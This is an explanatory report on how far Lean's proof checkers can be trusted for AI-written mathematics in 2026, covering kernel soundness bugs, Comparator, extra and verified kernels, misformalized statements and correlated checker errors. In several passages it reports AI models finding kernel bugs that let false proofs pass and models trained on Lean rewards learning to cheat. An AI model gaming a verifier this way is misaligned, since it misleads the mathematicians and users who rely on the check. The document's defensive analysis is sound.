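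Other events that summer support Breitner's explanation. Patrick Hulin had also used an AI model to find his bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed on July 22. Within days of the Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more bugs in the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. But Kumar's model may still have read the report, and both explanations may be true.

The danger depends on which account is right. If the model had read the report, it needed to find only one new bug. But if it found both bugs by itself, attackers with similar models could probably find two unknown bugs and get a false proof past up-to-date checkers.

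By the time Kumar published, the latest nanoda would have rejected his proof. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date. Lean (2026) urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Attackers can also learn from a public bug fix how to fool anyone who hasn't updated.

### Comparator

For a proof that may be malicious, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called Comparator, together with external checkers, as the "gold standard".

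Comparator checks proofs from an untrusted author, such as an AI system. The user writes a trusted file with the definitions and the statement to be proved, and the AI supplies another file with the proof. Comparator checks that the AI has proved the same statement, with the same definitions, and has used only permitted assumptions. This stops the AI from quietly changing a definition to make the theorem easier. Comparator also exports the proof and has a kernel recheck it where metaprograms in the AI's file can't interfere. The user still has to make sure that the trusted statement correctly expresses the intended theorem.

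Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, classify the faults the developers had repaired since July. This table leaves out two repairs that fixed no known soundness problem.

| Fault in the kernel | Soundness bug | Could get past Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables allowed in "opaque" definitions (Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
| Phantom parameters not checked (the Collatz bug) | Yes | Yes |
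| An error in the module system | Yes | No |
| Some types not recognised as possible propositions | Yes | Yes |
| Users could choose names that the kernel uses internally | Yes | No |
| Other missing checks for stray variables | Possibly | No |

Comparator by itself therefore stopped three of the five definite soundness bugs. According to the notes, some of the bugs work only if a malicious metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, and the exported proof does not include the metaprogram. A bad definition that exploits the Collatz bug is part of the proof, so it is exported to the second kernel. If that kernel is another copy of the official one, it wrongly accepts the definition too.

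The bug about propositions also remained after the export. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, but it can't treat the numbers 0 and 1 as equal. The kernel therefore has to determine which types are propositions. Sometimes whether a type is a proposition depends on a variable, and the kernel failed to detect some of these cases.

The name clash resembles Coq's old bug with the letter α. Lean's kernel gives its auxiliary types names containing `_nested`, and until August users could choose such names too.

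A current version of nanoda doesn't have the Collatz bug, and de Moura says it caught every mistake Selsam found, including the one about propositions. Comparator and a current nanoda together would therefore have stopped all five bugs. Comparator's online version now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track new versions of nanoda daily.

### Hardening the kernel

Lean 4.33.0 also added checks that fix no known soundness bug but should make unknown ones harder to exploit. The kernel now checks nested inductive types more strictly and compares the names in projections. It also checks the types of local variables earlier and tests more of the conditions its code relies on.

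Version 4.33.1 followed on August 21 with more repairs, including a stricter rule for inductive types (Lean, 2026). When a definition mentions the type being defined, it must now use exactly the declared parameters. For example, a definition of "tree of A" may mention "tree of A" but not "tree of pairs of A". Previously, definitions could break this rule in places that the kernel did not check.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that an error in Lean's function for extracting part of a string could make the editor put check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The error was present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, but it was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

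### More kernels

De Moura's main remedy is to check each proof with several kernels, as he had already argued in March. By October, Lean came with four besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them. De Moura explains that it also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which might otherwise lead to a wrong verdict.

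Many other people have written kernels for Lean. On November 26, 2026, the date of its newest entry, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs that it should reject. In the results from Lean, 15 checkers rejected all 97. Another 12 accepted none but gave no verdict on some, because they declined the test, crashed or ran out of time. The other nine each accepted at least one invalid proof.

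Together, these nine checkers made 29 wrong acceptances, on only 14 of the 97 tests. At least three checkers made a wrong acceptance on each of the following tests.

| Invalid proof | Checkers that accepted it |
|---|---|
| rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| rec-rule-proof-irrel | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean |
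| nested-name-capture | nanoclo-fortran, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| nested-rec-rule-nfields | nanoclo-fortran, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| nested-rec-hijack | rpylean, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |

Some of this overlap probably comes from shared code, since the two metalean checkers have the same version number and the two nanoclo checkers share a name. But checkers from four separate projects seem to have wrongly accepted the first test. Going by its name, the test involves nested types and the rule that any two proofs of a proposition are equal, so it may be a case that programmers easily get wrong.

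Nested types cause a large share of the wrong acceptances. Only five of the 97 invalid proofs have "nested" in their names, but they account for 16 of the 29. One of the five, nested-unused-param, looks like a test for the Collatz bug, and metalean-fast still accepts it.

The 36 entries are also not all independent. Several are versions of the same checker, with two called pestka, two called kefir and three called tenet. Grouping entries by name, and counting con-leche and its relatives as one group, leaves about 26 groups. Some checkers with different names are related too. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* describes that program as written from scratch and "not a nanoda fork", which suggests that forks of nanoda are common.

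Lean's own selection of checkers has similar overlaps. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche, and both give no verdict on the same nine tests as a third checker, con-agua. Lean4lean's code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and included the Collatz bug, so running lean4lean in July would not have exposed the false proof. Nanoda is therefore especially valuable as a check on the official kernel.

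None of the four additional kernels accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs. This is reassuring about known errors, but developers write many of these tests after someone finds a bug. The tests for the Collatz bug, for instance, went into the Arena only after Kumar's proof.

More kernels also mean more false rejections. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs, including a large one named navier-stokes-euler.

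Sometimes two kernels disagree and neither is wrong. The Arena accepts either verdict on 30 tests because they concern corner cases that aren't known to affect soundness. In one of them, nested-nonuniform-param, the official kernel rejects the input and nanoda accepts it. So someone who understands Lean's theory has to look at each disagreement.

### A smaller kernel

Paulson draws a different lesson from the Collatz proof in a post five days later. He thinks the kernels of Lean and Rocq do too much. The Lean bug was in the code for nested inductive types, and several Rocq bugs were in the code for recursive functions. In his view, neither kind of code belongs in a kernel.

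Isabelle and HOL Light construct such things from simpler principles. For example, the even numbers are the smallest set that contains 0 and also contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. A proof assistant could have a built-in rule that such sets exist, but then the kernel must correctly check which definitions the rule allows. The proof assistant can instead prove that the set exists by taking the numbers that belong to every set with these two properties. If a mistake in the code that constructs this proof makes it invalid, the kernel will reject it.

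The resulting kernel can be very small. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts HOL Light's at about 400 lines of code. Coq's had grown to 18,000 lines by 2022. Paulson recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He says Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, though still few.

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, also thinks that storing complete proofs for a second checker wastes memory. HOL Light and Isabelle use an older design called LCF, which treats "theorem" as a protected type of data. Only the functions in the kernel can create a theorem. One might take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return the theorem "B". All other code has to call these functions to create one, so the system can discard the steps of a proof as it goes. Paulson says he needs a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory to run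 six automatic provers at once, not to store proofs.

Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam had found. They seem to mean different things by catching an error. Selsam found the bugs by examining the kernel with an AI, and nanoda then rejected proofs that exploited them. Paulson appears to want a bug that people discovered because a second checker had rejected a proof. De Moura's evidence is more relevant to someone who has received an untrusted proof, since it shows that nanoda would have stopped these attacks.

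De Moura also has a good argument for storing proofs. A stored proof can be checked in a separate process, or on another computer, where the author's code can't interfere with the kernel. That is how Comparator stops bugs like Hulin's. In the LCF design, the kernel and the untrusted code normally run in the same process, and the programming language has to protect the kernel. Isolation matters more when the author is an AI system that may look for ways around the rules.

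Still, Paulson is probably right that complexity was the underlying problem, and the Arena's results on nested types support him. Carneiro recounts that Lean's designers once wanted a simpler kernel than Coq's, partly because people periodically found soundness bugs in Coq. He says nobody ever reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Few people may have been looking, however. The developer Arthur Adjedj is now working on simpler kernels for Lean.

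Paulson concedes that building everything from simple principles is tedious. He isn't sure why theories like Lean's don't do it, but he suspects a technical reason. If there is one, Lean's developers can simplify their code but can't copy HOL Light's approach. Moving to HOL Light wouldn't help someone who already has a Lean proof, because the two systems use different logics.

### A kernel with its own proof

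The third remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. Candle, a version of HOL Light, has such a proof, and Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for soundness. HOL Light's small kernel also helps, since it leaves much less code to verify.

Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do the same for Lean, but in July its proof of consistency did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says that trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug, which is plausible because nobody can correctly prove that a faulty kernel is consistent. Until the proof was finished, though, users of lean4lean had no protection from this bug.

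The con-leche kernel came with a proof of consistency from the start. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a suitable model within set theory. False is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False if the program runs as written. Con-leche takes only about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib.

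By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so every proof of this kind has to assume something. Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt.

A more practical worry is that a bug in the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, could have let a flawed proof through. This seems unlikely, since the known bugs require unusual code and Breitner was watching for problems. The Arena also uses con-leche's files as one of its valid tests, and nanoda accepts them.

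Errors in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche misbehave. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, and proved with a verification tool called Aeneas that con-ron follows the same algorithm. The two kernels are compiled by different compilers, so a compiler bug that affects one is very unlikely to affect the other. Their shared design is an advantage here because the proof covers the design, and only the compilers remain in doubt.

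De Moura expects the proof for lean4lean to be complete within months. It will be useful even though con-leche already has one, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. Any step that Carneiro can't prove may point to a bug in the kernel that nearly everyone uses.

For now, a user with a Lean proof from an untrusted source can run `lake check --paranoid`, which checks it with several kernels, plus two whose correctness is supported by proofs. This may not be practical for the largest AI-written projects. One has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

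## What was checked in the AI proofs of 2026

The companies that announced Lean proofs of famous results in 2026 had normally run them through the kernel first. Readers still needed to know what the formal statements meant, which axioms the proofs assumed and who had reviewed them.

### Twelve statements and three axioms

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Finding the arguments cost about $2,000 in computing at list prices, probably less than paying specialists to read them.

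The manuscript has 249 pages. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) points out that a reader can check the formal version by starting with twelve main statements, which a file in the repository lists by name. The same file gives the three axioms, which are the same ones Mathlib relies on: `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` lets an author treat related objects as equal.

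Quartz (2026) took the repository's `sorry` count of zero to mean that every step was fully verified, but a proof without any `sorry` can still assume its conclusion as an axiom. The list of axioms the proof depends on reveals any such assumption. The main files also don't use `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

The one small weakness was the version of Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) records that the repository specified Lean 4.32.0 on August 2. That version still had the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, though Lean's developers had fixed the bug five days earlier. Triggering the bug requires code that bypasses the elaborator, so the ten proofs are very unlikely to depend on it. Anyone can rule it out by rechecking the proofs with a newer kernel.

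The repository listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun. By contrast, when one of OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, the company had sent the proof privately to mathematicians, and nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper.

Reading twelve statements is also harder than it sounds, because each depends on definitions. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on Lean's forum, Timothy Chow argued that a claimed proof of a famous conjecture is much easier to check than a new theorem from a preprint. A famous conjecture may have a public Lean statement that many people have already examined, as the Riemann hypothesis did. Some of OpenAI's ten results had no such statement. One of these is that a problem about lattices is hard to solve even approximately, to within a factor of n^(1/400),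 and nobody would have written that exponent into Lean before seeing the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a complete Lean proof. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described related work with Levent Alpöge. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results he made public, and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it. Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form people can follow.

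The value of a time-stamp depends on the statement it is attached to. Under the official description of the prize problem, a proof of any one of four statements is enough. In two of them, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. In the other two, which allow an outside force, smooth solutions sometimes fail to exist. A reader therefore has to check which of the four the Lean file contains, and whether it uses the right equation. Buckmaster's fourth result, for example, was about a "hypo-dissipative" version of the equation, in which friction is weaker.

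When a reader of Fortnow's blog asked how far to trust the Lean proof, another replied that an incorrectly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean. The evidence on whether Lean has such a bug is unusually good. The Lean Kernel Arena includes a test called navier-stokes-euler, an exported proof of 1.5 gigabytes, about a quarter the size of its Mathlib test. The results page identifies the test only by name and size, so it could contain OpenAI's proof or the work of Buckmaster and Alpöge. In late November, the 36 checkers gave these results.

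| Result | Checkers |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 27, including the official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron |
| Declined | kiota, evmlean, mini, lean4cobol, canonical-min, metalean-slow |
| Ran out of time | overfull, vow-lean-kernel |
| Rejected | lean4lean |

Of the 27 checkers that accepted the proof, 21 accepted none of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel took about 11 minutes, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, took about 16 seconds.

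The rejection by lean4lean is almost certainly false, because the verified kernel con-leche accepts the proof. Five of lean4lean's six other false rejections are in tests that measure speed, so it may be running into a limit of its own. But lean4lean is one of the kernels that `lake check --paranoid` runs, so someone who ran the command on this proof without knowing this might be alarmed to see one checker reject a proof that the others accept.

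### How a statement can go wrong

Misformalization is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose that a problem defines n as the smallest positive even number and asks for its value. Here is a Lean version:

```lean
theorem smallest_even (n : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < n) (heven : Even n)
    (hmin : ∀ m < n, ¬ Even m) : n = 7 :=
  (hmin 0 hpos ⟨0, rfl⟩).elim
```

The theorem assumes that n is positive, that n is even, and that no number smaller than n is even. It concludes that n equals 7, and the proof is valid. The assumptions look right, but they contradict one another because 0 is even and smaller than any positive n, so Lean can derive anything from them. The third assumption should have covered only positive numbers smaller than n.

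Experienced people make the same kind of mistake. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) describes one in a library of statistical learning theory. The theorem concerns quantities that behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Before each round the expected winnings are zero, and the actual winnings become known only after the round. The Lean version required the winnings to be known before the round. Winnings known in advance with an expected value of zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to games where no money changes hands. The correction was titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

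A formal statement can also omit a condition. In October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of AI-written mathematics, and one manuscript in it requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles). OpenAI acknowledges in its notes that the Lean version omits this requirement. Whether such an omission matters depends on the condition's role in the theorem. Dropping it strengthens a theorem about all two-dimensional complexes, but weakens a theorem that says a two-dimensional complex with some property exists, because a complex of any dimension with that property would then be enough.

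In other cases the Lean proof covers only part of a paper. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a paper in the October collection whose Lean files contain selected geometric bounds but not the paper's functional inequalities. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which catalogues the collection, marks some Lean files as "supplied, unbuilt", meaning the files exist but the cataloguers did not compile them. Someone who reads only that a paper "has a Lean proof" could easily miss either limitation.

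### An audit of five benchmarks

Nobody has counted how often the statements in the 2026 announcements are wrong. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are collections of Lean statements that AI systems try to prove. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks. Together, the versions contain 10,318 statements, many of them copies of one another.

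The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of which are only warnings. About 1,500 of these warnings concern divisions where nothing in the statement rules out a zero denominator. Lean defines division by zero as 0, and it also gives 0 for the square root of −1 and for 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A formula that uses one of these values may no longer match the original problem, or the case may never arise.

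The program could prove 398 of the faults it found, for example by giving a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict one another. ProverBench, a benchmark of only 325 statements, accounts for 208 of them. Nearly all of those 208 seem to come from declaring facts as axioms, which a solver could then cite instead of proving anything. The other 9,993 statements have 190 proven faults, or about one for every 50 statements. The real error rate is probably higher, because these checks can't compare a Lean statement with the original problem.

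Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 unprovable statements with certified faults and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, many statements were too easy because they were weaker than the problems they came from, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, their effects may happen to cancel out and leave the score roughly right.

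An AI prover sometimes exposes a faulty statement by proving it too easily. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124 in Lean because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle produced a trivial proof.

### Can a model read the statement?

Language models can help compare statements, though not yet reliably enough to replace a reader. In the benchmark audit, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but readers would waste many hours on false alarms.

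Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on 197 cases from 18 real Lean projects. Each case contains a mathematical claim, its Lean version and the definitions needed to understand it. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly and got about 34 wrong. Always answering "misaligned" would have scored 56%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the reference answers, and a person judged only the cases it was unsure about. The score therefore partly measures how well two related models agree.

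The study left out several well-known OpenAI and Anthropic repositories because they have no traceable history of changes. Outsiders can see the final published statements, but not which errors the companies corrected along the way.

Software can reduce how much a person has to read. The main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool called Lean Compass picked out 14 of these as the ones a reader has to understand to know what the theorem states.

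### The reversed condition in Chapter 6

An objection to one of OpenAI's ten results shows a different weakness in prose proofs. The result, in Chapter 6 of the August manuscript, is about games in which a referee sends one question to each of two players, who can't communicate but may share an entangled quantum state. In the repeated version, described in MathWorld's *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the players play n independent copies at once and must win them all. OpenAI proved that for every such game that the players can't win with certainty, their best chance of winning all n copies falls exponentially as n grows.

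One step of the proof builds a set D of copies. Suppose the players have won every copy in D and their average chance of losing a remaining copy is above δ. Then at least one remaining copy has a chance of losing above δ. Adding it to D multiplies the chance of winning every copy in D by less than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, twenty additions bring that chance below about 12%.

An early audit reported that the manuscript had this condition backwards, using the chance of winning instead of the chance of losing. If so, the step would have failed, because players who always win would satisfy the reversed condition every time, yet their chance of winning everything would stay at 1.

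The manuscript was correct. Its symbol for losing is the symbol for winning with a bar on top, and the program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. The false rejection was caused by a tool that people don't usually think of as part of a mathematical check. An AI reviewer that works from extracted text could make the same mistake.

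The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it could not have settled the dispute about the manuscript. A formal proof doesn't have to follow the written one, so a printed lemma can be false even when the final result is true. Withdrawing one objection also doesn't show that the rest of the chapter is sound. The audit draws on 18 assessments of the ten chapters, and only one covers Chapter 6. None reports an error in a main result that has survived further checking. However, the assessments vary in depth, and the audit does not claim to reconstruct the ten proofs.

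Reviewers had the most serious reservations about Chapter 8. It proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume, (n+1)ⁿ/n!, of an n-dimensional convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the largest possible area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Neither reviewer found an error, but one asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to verify. The theorem also has a Lean proof, so this criticism of the explanation gives little reason to doubt the result.

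Explanation still matters to specialists. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of the Chapter 6 theorem in 2016. The day after the release, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) that he presumed the new proof was correct, partly because of Lean, but did not yet understand it. He found the key idea deep in the paper, introduced as if it were obvious.

### Proving the result again

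Someone who proves a theorem again starts from its intended meaning, so a second proof can confirm the result even if the Lean statement is wrong. Rechecking the Lean proof with another kernel can't do this.

*Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) proves a stronger version of the Chapter 6 theorem. If players can win a single game with probability at most 1 − ε, their chance of winning n copies falls at a rate that depends on a power of ε. OpenAI's bound uses the 13th power and Song's uses the third. For ε = 0.1, these powers are 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻³, so Song's theorem guarantees a useful decline after far fewer copies. Song says the new proof replaces one component of the method, so it may share other steps with OpenAI's proof, including any mistakes in them.

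A second proof confirms a result only if it reaches the same conclusion. Connes's rigidity conjecture says that certain infinite groups are determined by an algebra built from them. OpenAI disproved it by constructing infinitely many different groups with the same algebra, and Shuoxing Zhou independently found two such groups. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, Zhou's result confirms that the conjecture is false but does not confirm the infinite family. Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so his work was independent of OpenAI's project but not of its models.

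The Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted in October, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI's refutation was supported by a Lean proof, a separate refutation from Anthropic, and simpler proofs that researchers posted within days.

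The simpler proofs matter because a theorem about running time depends on what counts as a step. If a formal definition let a program multiply two enormous numbers in a single step, the program could hide an exponential amount of work in that step, and a kernel would still accept a proof based on the definition. Specialists would notice the problem in a short argument written in ordinary language, but they would have to search for it in the Lean code. Fortnow had suspected in September that formal proofs in this field are especially long compared with the human versions.

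### A bet on a flawed proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal proof bet $256, to go to the winner's choice of charity, on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it on a public forum. At least 48 hours must then pass before anyone finds the flaw, which may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

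Max, who has a background in computer security, expects this to happen. His main reason is that AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on Lean proofs, because the rewards are automatic, and models trained this way have repeatedly learned to cheat. He also doubts that anyone can find every weakness in a complicated system, and cites attacks that exploit the physics of memory chips.

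Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees that people will find more kernel bugs and that models will try to exploit them. He thinks experts will notice these attempts, because an attack on Lean needs unusual commands, which are easy to search for, and Lean provides many ways to inspect a suspicious definition. Experts can also examine an exported proof safely, since the file contains no code that could run on their machine.

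Thomas has the better case on kernel bugs in short proofs. He admits that a small trick inside a huge project is different, now that models can write 100 million lines of code, and that he has thought less about misleading statements. Misleading statements are probably Max's best chance. A wrong definition needs no strange commands and gives the same result in every kernel, and Comparator will pass it if the trusted statement contains the mistake. The gambling theorem had this kind of error, and two days is a short time to find one among thousands of lines of definitions.

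The bet runs until September 2027, and no publicly known proof had met its conditions by early December 2026. The terms favour Thomas in one respect, because Max will lose if a flawed proof that should count goes undetected for the whole year.

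## How checker errors combine with model errors

How far a user can trust an answer that has passed a checker depends as much on the model's accuracy as on the checker's error rates. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This table shows what happens to 10,000 answers from models of different accuracy.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
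|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |

In the last row, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong, because even a rare mistake adds up over 9,900 wrong answers. In general, if a is the share of the model's answers that are right, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

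a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f).

The numerator counts the right answers that pass, and the denominator counts all answers that pass. The formula assumes that f and r hold for this model's answers to this kind of problem, and that the accuracy is the model's accuracy on the same kind of problem. A model that gets 90% of exam questions right may get 1% of research problems right, and the same checker's approval of a research answer is then much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

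For someone who has an accepted answer, false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by (1 − r)/f, where r is the false rejection rate and f is the false acceptance rate. With r at 10% and f at 1%, the multiplier is 90. Halving the false acceptance rate would double it to 180, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 100.

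Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable as the model improves. If 99% of a model's 10,000 answers are right, the checker rejects 990 right answers and 99 wrong ones. About 91% of its rejections are then mistakes, so a user should suspect the checker before the model.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of model accuracy on programs written by Qwen3-4B. The checkers were the sample tests that come with each programming problem, which never reject a correct program. In one collection of problems, the tests accepted 8.7% of the wrong programs, and 20.7% of the accepted programs were wrong. In another, the tests accepted 12.1% of the wrong programs, not much more, but 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. By the formula, the model was right about 25% of the time in the first collection and only 6% in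 the second.

### A hundred attempts and a hundred steps

People often let a model try again until an answer passes the checker. Suppose 100 attempts are all wrong, and the checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it rejects all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one wrong answer passes about 63% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the checker would need a false acceptance rate of about one in 10,000.

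Retries are most harmful on problems that the model can't solve. If a model always solves half of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, 98.9% of its accepted answers are right when it makes one attempt at each problem, as in the table. If it instead makes up to 100 attempts at each problem and stops at the first acceptance, almost every problem it can solve ends with a right answer, but 63% of those it can't solve end with an accepted wrong answer. Only 61% of the accepted answers are then right, although the model and the checker haven't changed.

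Real attempts are not independent. A fixed program that rejects a wrong answer once will reject it every time, so submitting that answer 100 times is no more likely to get it accepted than submitting it once. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answer checkers in which errors on eight responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means independence and 1 means the errors always occurred together. Part of this correlation may only reflect that some problems are harder to grade. But a model that sees why an attempt failed can adjust the next one, and may get a wrong answer accepted sooner than the calculation suggests.

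A similar calculation applies to a long computation in which each step uses the result of the one before. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of a silent error, the chance that the computation goes wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 steps it is about 63%. This assumes that the errors are independent, that any one of them spoils the result, and that nothing later reveals it. If errors cluster, perhaps because one faulty routine carries out several steps, the figure for 100 steps will be different, but it cannot exceed 10% (100 times 0.1%).

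Only silent errors belong in this calculation, because an error like Sage's endless loop keeps the computation from finishing. A final check that doesn't depend on the steps can remove the problem. For example, multiplying a number's proposed factors shows whether they give that number, however many steps it took to find them.

### Checkers that fail on the same inputs

If two checkers each accept 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept the same wrong answer 0.01% of the time. But suppose they share a tenth of their errors, so that both accept the same 0.1% of wrong answers. Each also accepts another 0.9% independently, and these errors coincide on about 0.008% of wrong answers. In total, both checkers accept about 0.11% of wrong answers, about eleven times as many as if their errors were independent. Nearly all of these are shared errors, so adding a third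 checker with the same weakness would hardly help.

For the model that is right 1% of the time, approval from one checker gave a 48% chance of a right answer. Approval from two would raise this to 98.8% if their errors were independent, but only to 88% if they shared a tenth of their false acceptances. (Both figures assume that false rejections are independent, so that 81% of right answers pass both checkers.)

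In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

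Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and small angles have nearly equal cosines. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases when testing for it.

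Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that many of the faults behind the shared failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Their critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, blamed the results on poor development methods. Knight and Leveson replied that failures were also not independent in a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own.

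Extra programs help even when they share failures. According to the same reply, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess was smaller than for the students' programs, but when the AI programs failed together, many more of them failed at once. In an average group of three, at least two programs were wrong on 131 of the 429 inputs, compared with about 40 of 1,255 for the students. Voting therefore reduced failures only to about a third, from 387 to 131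 per million. Even so, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson, who wrote that specification, did not think it caused the students' shared mistakes. If the specification is ambiguous, some of the failures counted against the AI programs may come from reasonable readings that differ from the reference program's.

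Using different models helps, but their failures are still not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt, so a second version of an AI-written checker is more useful if it comes from a different model than if the same model rewrites it in another language.

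Language models that judge answers share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

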